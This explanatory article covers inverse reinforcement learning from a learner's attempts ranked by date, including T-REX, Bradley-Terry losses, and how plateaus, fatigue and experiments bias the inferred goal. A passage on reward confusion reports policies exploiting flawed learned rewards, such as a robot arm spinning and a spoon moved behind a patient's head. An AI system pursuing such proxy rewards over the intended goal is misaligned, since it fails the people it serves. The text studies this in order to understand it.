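# Using the order of a learner's attempts as a ranking of their quality

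## Ranking attempts by when they were made

Someone who watches another person practise can often work out what the practice is for, even if nobody explains the goal or scores the attempts. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Bob, a French visitor to Japan who speaks no Japanese. He watches his friend Alice learn a traditional board game from her grandfather, playing him repeatedly until she can beat him. Bob does not know the rules, and the question is whether he can deduce from these games what the players are trying to do, and then perhaps outplay them both.

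Alice is the learner here and Bob the observer. Their situation is a variant of inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which expresses the goal by giving states or actions numerical scores, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Most methods assume that the behaviour comes from an expert who already acts almost optimally, so they do not fit Alice. Even an expert's behaviour does not identify a single reward function, because a great many make it look optimal, including one that scores everything zero and so makes all behaviour equally good.

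A learner's attempts can contain information that an expert's do not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit. She gets into dangerous situations that an expert may never enter, and her behaviour there helps to show which states are good and which to avoid. To use this information, an observer has to assume something about how the attempts are related. Jacq and colleagues' observer assumes that a reward function motivates the learner and that she improves, as measured by that function, while he watches. If she does, later attempts should be better than earlier ones, so he can rank the attempts by date instead of by score, placing every later attempt above every earlier one.

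### From a ranking to a reward function

An attempt (a "trajectory" in technical papers) is one complete try at the task, recorded as a sequence of states and, where the observer can see them, actions. Its return is the total reward it collects. Suppose the observer has several attempts ranked from worst to best, whatever the source of the ranking. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method for turning such a ranking into a reward function. T-REX uses a neural network to assign a number to each state, adds up these numbers over each attempt, and adjusts the network until higher-ranked attempts tend to have higher totals.

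The adjustment needs a measure of how badly a reward function fits a ranking. T-REX takes it from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ for two attempts, $\hat r(s)$ for the reward that the network assigns to state $s$, and $\hat R(\tau)$ for the estimated return, the sum of $\hat r(s)$ over all states in the attempt. The probability that a judge prefers $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$ is then

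$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\tau_j)-\hat R(\tau_i))}}$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. Only the gap between the two returns matters. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the same formula to learn from people's judgements of short video clips, and they compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts the chance that one beats the other.

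The ranking loss adds up the surprise over all ranked pairs:

$$L=-\sum_{(i,j)\in \mathcal{P}}\log P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs in which the ranking puts $\tau_j$ above $\tau_i$, and the logarithm is natural. Fitting means adjusting $\hat r$ to make $L$ as small as possible. A pair adds 0.05 to the loss if its estimated returns agree with the ranking by a gap of 3, 0.69 if they are equal, and 3.05 if they disagree with the ranking by 3. For larger disagreements, the penalty grows about one for one with the gap, so a few pairs that contradict all the others can strongly affect the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. Adding the same amount to every attempt's return changes none of the probabilities.

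When the reward function is a weighted sum of features, the simplest kind, one can work out by hand what a ranked pair contributes. Suppose Bob counts the pieces captured and the pieces lost in each of Alice's games, and gives these counts unknown weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. In a later game she captures three more pieces than in an earlier one and loses one fewer. If the later game is better, then $3w_1-w_2>0$, which rules out half of all possible pairs of weights. In another comparison, the better game has one fewer capture and four fewer losses, so $-w_1-4w_2>0$. Together, the two conditions require $w_2<0$, which means that losing pieces is bad. The relative weights found by fitting are the inferred direction, which defines what counts as improvement.

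Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calculate how quickly such conditions reduce ambiguity about the reward function. Any strictly ranked pair rules out the all-zero reward function, a common problem in learning from experts. If the conditions were random cuts through the space of weights, $\log_2(1/(1-x/100))$ of them would remove $x$ per cent of the ambiguity, so seven would remove 99 per cent. Real attempts do not supply random cuts, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, and a game nearly identical to another adds almost no information. The calculation also assumes that each pair is ranked correctly, since a pair in the wrong order favours the half of the space that does not contain the true weights.

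### A timestamp in place of a judge

Everything so far works with any ranking. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors provided it by comparing pairs of clips. They compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, at three to five seconds a pair, which took between 30 minutes and five hours in total. Ranking whole attempts requires fewer judgements. Brown and colleagues used 12 attempts per Atari video game, which make 66 pairs. But someone must still know what good play looks like, and Bob does not.

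Ranking attempts by time removes this requirement. We number the attempts by date and let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every pair with $i<j$. The formula for the probability, the loss and the fitting stay the same. Brown and colleagues made this change in one experiment, with attempts from the training runs of simulated robots. There are other ways to replace the judge. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) ranks by outcome, placing the records of patients who remained stable above those of patients who went into shock. One can also copy a demonstrator's behaviour, add growing amounts of random noise to the copy, and rank the noisier attempts lower.

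The Bradley-Terry model describes a judge who is unsure between similar attempts and rarely errs between very different ones. Given two equally good attempts, this judge picks each about half the time, so the labels cancel out over many comparisons. Ranking by time always favors the later attempt, however small or large the difference in quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, which are that preferences are transitive, that they come from a single scalar reward, that their probability depends only on the difference in reward, and that the pairs are independent of one another. Time order is always transitive, while human preferences sometimes aren't, but it violates independence because one bad attempt can make many pairs wrong. If the last of 12 attempts is the worst, all 11 pairs that include it are wrong, out of 66 in total.

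Ranking by date compares whole attempts, such as Alice's ninth and tenth games. This order is easy to confuse with the order of moments within one attempt, such as the opening and endgame of her ninth game. T-REX also uses some of the order within attempts, because it usually trains on short clips cut from them. Each clip takes the rank of its attempt, which adds errors, since a bad game can contain a good minute. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues added a rule that the clip from the better attempt must not start earlier in its game than the clip from the worse one. They report better results with this rule than with random clips, and suggest as one reason that it favours reward functions that rise as a game progresses. This assumes that being further into the task is better, which can be true even for a learner who never improves. The Atari attempts were ordered by their true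 scores, so the rule's benefit there did not depend on practice dates.

### How much improvement the observer assumes

"The learner gets better" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in how much they ask of the learner.

The strictest version of the assumption is that each attempt is better than the one before, so $R(\tau_1)<R(\tau_2)<R(\tau_3)<\cdots$, where $R(\tau)$ is the true return of attempt $\tau$. The time order then matches the true order, which ranks attempts by their true return, and every pair in $\mathcal{P}$ is correct.

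Jacq and colleagues require only that the learner's policy improves, where a policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions at a given stage of learning. A policy $\pi_2$ improves on $\pi_1$ if $J(\pi_2)>J(\pi_1)$, where $J$ is the expected return, roughly the average return over very many attempts with the same policy. (They also discount later rewards, which makes no difference here.) One policy can produce good and bad attempts, so this version can hold while the strict one fails. Suppose Alice's policy in the first week gives 4 or 8 points with equal chance, and her policy in the second week gives 5 or 9 with equal chance. Her expected return rises from 6 to 7. But if Bob sees one game from each week, he has a one in four chance of seeing an 8 followed by a 5.

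Time order can even misrank most pairs of attempts when the learner has improved by the definition. Suppose the first policy always earns 5 points, and the second earns 4 points 80 per cent of the time and 20 points otherwise. The expected return rises from 5 to 7.2, but time order is wrong in 80 per cent of comparisons between the two. Rare large successes can raise an average, but a ranking of single attempts ignores how much better one attempt is than another. An observer who relies on rising expected returns should therefore compare averages over several attempts from each policy.

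The weakest version is only that quality rises on average over the whole record. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives one exact form of it, the no-regret learner. Regret is the learner's total shortfall after $T$ choices, compared with making the best choice every time. A learner is no-regret if this total grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero. The definition does not fix when the mistakes happen. Suppose a learner makes the best choice every time except at tries 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, where she makes a mistake with a shortfall of 1. After 100 tries she has made ten mistakes, an average shortfall of 0.1, and after 10,000 tries the average is 0.01. She is a no-regret learner even though her 10,000th try is worse than her second.

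An observer who assumes so little can also infer less about the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that from a no-regret learner one can in general recover which action is best, but not how the others compare. Their proof uses a learner who picks the same action every time. This behavior is equally consistent with a reward function that values only that action and one that values all actions the same. The order of the attempts would not help, because they are all identical.

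### Counting the pairs that time order gets wrong

The pairwise error rate measures how far a record departs from the strict version. It is the share of attempt pairs that time order ranks the wrong way round:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\text{number of pairs } i<j \text{ with } R(\tau_i)>R(\tau_j)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

with $n$ the number of attempts and $n(n-1)/2$ the number of pairs. Let six attempts, in order of date, have the true returns 2, 5, 4, 7, 3 and 8. They make 15 pairs. Time order fails on four of them: the 5 came before the 4 and before the 3, and the 4 and the 7 both came before the 3. The error rate is 4/15, or 27 per cent. Three of the four errors involve the fifth attempt, and without it the rate would be one pair in ten. A random order would give 50 per cent on average. Tied pairs count as neither right nor wrong in the numerator, although the ranking loss still pushes the later attempt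 above the earlier one.

The rate depends on which pairs one compares. Of the five pairs of neighbouring attempts in the same list, two (40 per cent) are in the wrong order. Attempts far apart in time usually differ more in quality, so for a learner who is improving, comparing early attempts with late ones tends to be more reliable than comparing yesterday's with today's. Any figure for how often the later attempt is better should therefore be reported with the distance between the attempts.

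Bob cannot compute $\varepsilon$ because he lacks the true returns, but researchers can compute it in tasks where they know the score and hide it from the observer. Brown and colleagues measured it for human judges by showing online workers pairs of videos of the Atari attempts and taking the most common of six answers per pair. The share of correct pairs ranged from 58.6 per cent in the racing game Enduro to 88.1 per cent in Breakout, so the human judgements that time order would replace were wrong for 12 to 41 per cent of pairs. In a separate test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, T-REX performed fairly well until about 15 per cent of the pairs were wrong. That test created errors by randomly swapping neighbours in the true order, which disorders the ranking only mildly. One ruined final attempt out of 12 produces a similar error rate, 17 per cent, but every error involves that attempt.

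### Plateaus, regressions, exploration and fatigue

Ramponi and colleagues object that many reinforcement learning algorithms do not produce constantly improving policies, and that human learners make mistakes that can interrupt their progress. There are several kinds of interruption. A plateau is a stretch of practice in which quality does not change, so time order ranks some attempts above others that are equally good. A regression is a drop in quality after earlier gains, as when Alice takes up a new opening and loses to her grandfather for a week. In an exploratory attempt, the learner accepts lower quality in order to find something out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a viewer who samples a range of film genres before settling on thrillers. Fatigue is a temporary loss of performance that practice causes and rest removes.

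Fatigue can make a learner perform worse even as her skill improves. Skill is her lasting ability, and performance is how much of it she shows in one attempt, which is all an observer sees. For example, Alice may play her worst game at the end of a long evening, even though she has never known the game better.

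## Theory: how plateaus, regressions and experiments bias the inferred goal

Suppose Bob ranks Alice's games by date and gets some of the pairs wrong. For two records with the same share of wrong pairs (the pairwise error rate), his inferred goal can be off by very different amounts, because the error also depends on what else about Alice's play was changing at the time. The examples below calculate this effect for a reward function that is a weighted sum of features. The numbers are invented, and the calculations were done for this reference.

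### How much each attempt counts

Let $\phi_k$ stand for the feature totals of attempt $k$ (captures, losses and so on) and $w$ for the weights, so that the estimated return is $w\cdot\phi_k$. Fitting typically starts with all weights at or near zero and moves them in the direction in which the ranking loss $L$ falls fastest. With time order, that direction is

$$-\nabla L(w)=\sum_{i<j}\frac{\phi_j-\phi_i}{1+e^{\,w\cdot(\phi_j-\phi_i)}}$$

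At $w=0$ every denominator equals 2, so the first step points along the plain sum of later-minus-earlier differences:

$$g=\sum_{i<j}(\phi_j-\phi_i)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(2k-n-1)\,\phi_k$$

The coefficient of attempt $k$ is the number of pairs in which it is the later attempt, $k-1$, minus the number in which it is the earlier one, $n-k$, which gives $2k-n-1$. With five attempts the coefficients are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the first and last attempts count most and the middle one has no effect. The coefficients do not depend on quality, so a feature gets a positive weight at this step if it is more common late in the record than early, for whatever reason.

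In later steps, a pair that the weights already put in the assumed order by a wide gap hardly affects the sum, because its denominator is large, while tied and misordered pairs still affect it substantially. If some set of weights puts every pair in the assumed order, the loss has no minimum, since doubling those weights always reduces it further. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that makes the smallest gap between any two ranked attempts as wide as possible for weights of a given overall size. In the examples, "complete fit" means this direction.

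### Pairs flipped at random

Imagine that Bob has a correct ranking, and that a careless copyist reverses each pair with probability $e$, independently of everything else. A pair with feature difference $\Delta$ then contributes on average

$$(1-e)\,\Delta+e\,(-\Delta)=(1-2e)\,\Delta$$

Every term shrinks by the same factor, so $g$ gets shorter but keeps its direction. It retains 70 per cent of its length at an error rate of 15 per cent, and 20 per cent at an error rate of 40 per cent. Any single record will deviate from this average, but by less as the number of pairs grows. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) gives the same identity for classifiers. It applies here because a ranked pair is a classification example whose input is the feature difference.

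Fully minimizing the loss is less robust to flipped labels. Van Rooyen and colleagues restate a result that Long and Servedio proved in 2010 for a family of losses that includes the logistic loss. For any fixed share of flipped labels, however small, there are data sets that a weighted sum of features could classify perfectly without the flips, but on which the best-fitting weights do no better than guessing. The result requires a model without a constant term, and a ranking model has none because constants cancel within a pair. The weights fit badly because a flipped pair with a wide gap incurs a large penalty, while correctly ordered pairs with wide gaps don't reduce the loss by a comparable amount.

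In a test on such a data set, with 800 training examples and a loss closely related to the logistic loss, flipping 10 per cent of the labels produced an average error of 15 per cent, and flipping 40 per cent produced an average error of 42 per cent. Training with a loss that is linear in the gap produced no errors at either rate. The optimal weights for the linear loss point along the sum of signed feature differences, which is also the direction of the first step.

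Long and Servedio's data set is a worst case, and the problem can be avoided in two ways. A sufficiently flexible reward function avoids it because flips at a rate below one half never change which order of a pair is more likely. A strong penalty on the squared size of the weights also works, because it keeps the weights near zero, where the logistic loss is almost straight. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the fitted direction then approaches that of the straight-line loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) extends the robustness of symmetric losses like this one from classification to a measure of ranking quality, and its experiments illustrate a drawback of the straight-line loss, which has no lower bound.

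### A plateau and a habit

Ranking attempts by date misorders some pairs systematically, not at random. Suppose Alice improves over four games and then plateaus, while she picks up a worthless habit, such as tapping the table, and does it more each game. For simplicity, assume that one of Bob's two features measures quality exactly and the other counts taps. The correct inference then puts all the weight on quality and none on tapping.

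| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Quality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Multiplying each row by the coefficients and summing gives 34 for quality and 50 for the habit. The inferred direction is about 56 degrees from the true one, and Bob concludes that tapping matters more than playing well. He would have got 10 and 0 from the first four games alone, an error of 0 degrees. No pair in the table is in the wrong order, so the pairwise error rate is zero in both cases.

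The last five games cause this because they form ten pairs of equal quality. If the reward function depends only on quality, each tie adds $\log 2$ to the ranking loss, and no weight on quality can reduce the total of 6.9. A weight on the habit can reduce it, because the habit differs between the games in every pair. At complete fit the two weights are equal, which is an error of 45 degrees.

Leaving out the ties would only partly correct the first step, which would still be 41 degrees off. The ties account for 20 of the habit's 50 points. The other 30 come from pairs such as the second game and the seventh, where quality and the habit both rose. The complete fit, however, would be exactly right without the ties, because quality alone can order all the remaining pairs.

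More practice of the same kind makes things worse. If the plateau continues to the twentieth game and the habit keeps growing by one, the sums are 106 and 1,224, and the error is 85 degrees. (The angles depend on units. Counting taps in pairs would halve the habit's sum and reduce the first error from 56 to 36 degrees.)

### Wrong goals from correct rankings

Experiments have produced a counterpart to the 30 points from correctly ordered pairs. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on pairs of attempts at simulated robot tasks. They labelled the pairs using the true reward, so no label was wrong. In Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm must touch a target, the learned reward function ranked 96.6 per cent of unseen pairs correctly after training on 52,326 pairs. A policy that maximised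 it reached the target in only 10 per cent of trials, compared with 82.7 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm folded up and spun, because fast rotation had been slightly more common in good attempts. In a task where a robot must scratch a patient's itch, the learned reward function was 92.8 per cent accurate, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 1.3 per cent of trials, compared with 97 per cent for one trained on the true reward.

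Removing irrelevant features from the input greatly improved results on Reacher but did not help in a task where a robot feeds a patient. There the reward function used a relevant feature in the wrong form. Most training attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the function learned to reward a smaller signed distance, and moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored better than feeding. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion and mentions a related one in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

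Tien and colleagues generated their attempts by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour. They also tried attempts from successive stages of training, the kind that time order would rank, and these gave similar or worse results in Reacher. Confusion did not occur in every task. For a running robot whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward function roughly agreed with the true one in the two larger data sets.

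They also varied the labels. One simulated user followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities and mislabelled just under 3 per cent of pairs, and another made random mistakes in 10 per cent. With noisy labels, test accuracy stayed high but the resulting policies got much worse, and adding more noisy pairs seemed to hurt. So the reassuring result about random flips holds for the first step and for losses that behave like it, but it may not hold for a neural network that is trained to convergence and then maximised by another program.

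### Fatigue and regressions

Time order made no outright errors in the plateau example, but it does when the learner gets tired. Suppose Alice plays six games in one evening with quality 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and her slowness is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 as she tires. The coefficients are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, so the sums are 9 for quality and 13 for slowness. Bob infers that good play is slow play, with an error of 55 degrees.

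Time order gets four of the fifteen pairs wrong here, or 27 per cent. A judge who ranked the same games by quality, leaving out ties, would produce sums of 19 for quality and −2 for slowness, which is a slight penalty on slowness. If 27 per cent of that judge's pairs were then reversed at random, the sums would average about 9 and −1. Time order has almost the same quality sum and error rate. But fatigue turns the small penalty on slowness into a reward larger than the one for quality, because the later game is the slower one in all four wrong pairs.

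Fitting longer does not correct this. Giving slowness twice the weight of quality puts all fifteen pairs in date order, including the four for which that order is wrong, and so fits the labels completely. The error grows to 63 degrees while the loss approaches zero. Testing on further pairs would not help Bob if he
labelled those by date as well, since games played while tired at the end of other evenings would confirm the mistake.

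Rest between evenings limits the error caused by fatigue. Suppose Alice repeats this evening ten times, with quality higher by one each night. Every evening contains the same mixture of fresh and tired games, so the differences in slowness between games from different evenings cancel out. Only pairs within an evening contribute to the slowness sum. The first-step sums become 6,030 for quality and 130 for slowness, an error of about one degree.

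The effect of a regression depends on when it happens. If quality drops by $d$ at attempt $k$, the quality sum changes by $-d(2k-n-1)$. An early drop raises the sum because it makes the later improvement look larger, a drop in the middle changes almost nothing, and a late drop lowers the sum sharply. If a learner peaks early and then declines, the sum can become negative. Five attempts with quality 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 give a sum of −4, so an observer would infer that the learner was trying to play badly. If Alice adopts a new opening in the last week of the record and loses with it, the opening that caused the drop still gets a positive weight because it came last.

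### A single experiment

Suppose that in one of five games Alice tries something she never does again, perhaps giving away her strongest piece to see what happens. Bob has a feature that equals 1 in that game and 0 in the others. Its sum is simply the coefficient of the game:

| Position of the experiment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-step weight on it (sum) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

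If she tries it second, Bob infers that it is bad. If she tries it third, he infers that it makes no difference, and if she tries it fourth, he infers that it is good. Whether the experiment won or lost her the game affects the sum for quality, but not the sum used for this inference.

At complete fit, the experiment's result does affect its weight, but in the wrong direction, because the fit uses the feature marking the experiment to cancel whatever made that game stand out from its neighbours. Suppose there are five games, the third is the experiment, and the other four have quality 0, 1, 3 and 4 in that order. If the experiment fails, with quality 0, time order still requires it to score above the second game. Quality alone cannot achieve that, so the feature gets a positive weight, twice that of quality. If the experiment succeeds brilliantly, with quality 6, it must still score below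 the fourth game, so the feature's weight is −4 times that of quality.

### Which departures average out

Random variation in the features of each game around a trend is the mildest departure from steady improvement. If the variation is unrelated to the date, its average contribution to $g$ is zero. A steady gain per game of one tenth of the game-to-game standard deviation produces a sum 1.2 times the size of the noise in that sum after 12 games, and 10 times after 50. This ratio should be judged by the number of games Bob has seen, since the 1,225 pairs that 50 games make are not independent.

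Experiments also average out if they are equally likely at any point, because the coefficients add up to zero. But learners have reason to experiment early, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' film viewer does before she settles on thrillers. Time order then penalises every genre she tried and dropped. This is right for the genres she disliked, but not for those she liked only a little less than thrillers or never gave a fair trial.

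A plateau introduces bias at the first step only if some feature drifts while it lasts. The same is true of a regression, though its effect also depends on where it occurs in the record. Fatigue is the most reliable source of bias within a session, because practice causes it and it tends to come with slowness, sloppiness or caution. Across sessions separated by rest, it behaves much more like noise.

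Extra data help only with departures that average out. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes the same distinction for an observer who fits a Bradley-Terry model but cannot see the full state and must estimate it with an imperfect model. Part of the error in the inferred reward comes from the limited number of comparisons, and more comparisons reduce it. The rest comes from the faulty state estimates and depends on how accurate they are.

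### Sensitivity to a wrong model of behaviour

"Later is better" is a model of how behaviour depends on a goal, and a small theoretical literature examines what happens when such models are wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact criterion for unlimited data. Suppose a model would lead to an acceptable reward function if it were true. When the real behaviour differs from the model's prediction, the inferred reward function is still acceptable if and only if the model would predict that behaviour for some other reward function that is equivalent to the true one for the observer's purposes, for example because both rank all policies in the same order. Their definitions cover any data that depend on a reward function, so one can apply them to ranked attempts.

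Random flips nearly pass this test. When the gap between two attempts is small, flipping labels at rate $e$ has the same effect as multiplying the reward function by $1-2e$, which leaves its rankings unchanged. When the gap is wide, the Bradley-Terry probability approaches 1 but the flipped probability stops at $1-e$, which no rescaling can reproduce. Flips therefore preserve the direction at the first step but may not preserve it at the full minimum. The plateau fails the test outright because Alice's eight games, ranked by date, look just like those of a learner with a different goal, one who values tapping as well as quality.

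Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate (how much less the learner values later rewards) or about how actions change the state, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one. They describe reward functions at that distance as nearly orthogonal, though by their formula the angle is 60 degrees, slightly more than the error in the plateau example. A wrong assumption about the temperature (how consistently the learner prefers better actions) is harmless because it only rescales the reward function, as random flips do for small gaps.

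Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too construct a tiny change in behaviour that causes an enormous error, but it has to bias the demonstrator at exactly the actions that the observer happens to record, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under an extra condition they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times D$$

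where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $D$ is the average divergence between real and assumed behaviour, and $c$ measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the parameters move. The condition is that $c$ is greater than zero everywhere. Better models of behaviour then guarantee a smaller bound on the error.

One of their tests used a simulated moon-landing game. The observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from a demonstrator whose training had stopped early, while assuming that the demonstrator was nearly optimal. The error in the inferred position grew less than proportionally with the divergence in behaviour. A policy copied from ten human players, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, gave the same pattern. In these experiments the observer had to infer only one number, and each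 simulated demonstrator stayed at one stage of learning, so no habit could change with the date of the attempt.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, though real data seldom determine one, and that the condition on $c$ is opaque. They also reject the squared distance between parameters as a measure, because a very small reward function and its opposite are close by that measure but lead to opposite behaviour. Their own results are limited by allowing almost any reward function as a candidate, and they acknowledge that ruling some out in advance could remove part of the problem. In the plateau example, Bob would have made no mistake if tapping had not been among his features.

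The hopeful bound is weak for time order. The logistic loss flattens out as gaps widen, so $c$ falls towards zero unless a penalty on large weights adds curvature. The divergence is not small either, because time order treats every tie as a certain win for the later game instead of an even chance. This gives a divergence of $\log 2$ per tied pair, however many games Bob watches.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a guarantee by limiting the learner's errors. Their learner chooses actions with probabilities that depend on her current estimates of their rewards, and the total error of those estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices. An observer who knows her temperature and the sum of the rewards can count how often she picks each action and convert the frequencies into reward estimates whose average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee requires her early mistakes to become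 a negligible share of the record, which a lasting plateau below her best would prevent.

An observer is misled by wrong assumptions about why a person performs poorly, not by the poor performance itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers who know which kind of irrationality a simulated person has with observers who always assume the standard noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a second one is too many steps ahead for her to consider. An observer who believes she considered both infers that the distant reward cannot be worth much more.

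## Theory and simulation: observers that model how the learner updates

Ranking attempts by time uses only the fact that one came after another. An observer with a theory of how the learner turns experience into new behaviour can also use the direction of each change, its size, or the moment when she gives something up. He then looks for the reward function that would make such a learner change in the way he saw. The methods below differ in how much they depend on steady improvement, and some hardly use the order of the attempts. The examples about Alice again use invented numbers.

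### Running an improvement backwards

Besides requiring that each policy improves on the last, Jacq and colleagues assume a rule by which it does. The simplest candidate is greedy improvement, in which the learner switches in every state to the action with the best prospects under her current policy. But a greedy learner never tries anything else, so this rule does not fit someone who is still exploring. They therefore use soft policy improvement, which makes better actions more likely and no action impossible:

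$$\pi_2(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}$$

Here $\pi_2(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the new policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of choosing $a$ and then following the old policy $\pi_1$, including a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of that bonus, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Taking logarithms gives $\alpha\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-\alpha\ln Z(s)$. Anyone who knows the new policy therefore knows $Q$ too, except for an amount that depends only on the state. $Q$ consists of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows under the old policy, and subtracting the second part leaves a reward function:

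$$\bar r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s'))\big]$$

The discount factor is $\gamma$, $s'$ is the next state, and KL measures how much the two policies differ at $s'$, with zero meaning they are the same. Jacq and colleagues prove that $\bar r$ differs from the true reward function only by a shaping term, $f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$, where $f$ is some function of the state. Over a whole attempt these terms cancel, except for the value of $f$ at the starting state, which the learner's choices cannot change. Both reward functions therefore have the same optimal policy.

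The theorem held in a small grid world. The first policy moved at random and scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised the score to 0.72. The observer used these two policies, both far from optimal, to recover a reward function whose best policy scored 5.68, the maximum.

However, the theorem assumes that the learner improved. Given any two policies that leave every action possible, the formula yields a reward function under which the second is a soft improvement on the first, even if the learner actually got worse. If Bob swapped Alice's first and second weeks by mistake, he would get a reward function that favours her first week's play, and he could not detect the error from the calculation.

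The later policy matters most when an attempt is a single choice, because nothing follows the choice. The second term then disappears, and the inferred reward is $\alpha\ln\pi_2(a)$. Suppose Bob looks only at which of three openings Alice plays, and in her second week she plays them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. With $\alpha=1$, the inferred rewards are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, whatever she played in the first week.

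### From two known policies to a record of attempts

A real observer sees attempts rather than policies, and usually sees more than two stages of learning. Jacq and colleagues first estimate each policy from the attempts made with it. They then infer a reward function from each consecutive pair of policies and fit a common reward function to all of these by least squares, with a separate shaping term for each pair. A single step where the learner got worse is therefore weighed against the many steps where it improved. For single choices, though, the common reward function is roughly an average of the logarithms of every policy except the first, so changing the order of the later policies would not affect it.

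They tested this procedure in the grid world on four kinds of learner, only one of which followed the assumed rule. The observer saw 1,000 sampled moves from each policy and assumed a value of $\alpha$ more than twice the true one. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Learner | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Improvements observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration (the assumed rule) | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
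| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Random steps between a uniform and an optimal policy | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |

The observer beat the learner in three cases and fell slightly short with Q-learning, an algorithm that updates its estimates of the value of actions move by move. That shortfall of 0.34 is less than half of either spread, so it may be chance. The random learner is the most informative case because the observer did well even though the learner's steps follow no learning rule. None of the four learners was built to plateau or regress, so the table is evidence about observers that assume the wrong update rule, but it provides little evidence about learners that stop improving or get worse.

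The same holds for their tests on simulated robots, where they chose which part of the training to show. They used updates 10 to 20 for the Reacher arm and updates 30 to 40 for a running robot. The records of the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant were noisier, so they took every fifth update between 10 and 30. Wider spacing makes each policy more likely to be better than the previous one in the record.

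On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 is its last, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the robots. The learners had stopped training early, which left room to outperform them. On Hopper the observer scored −0.99, about as far below the learner's starting point as the learner had risen above it. Jacq and colleagues suspect that Hopper's early falls caused this. A fallen robot stays down, so much of the record shows it on the ground, and the observer may have inferred that lying there was part of the goal.

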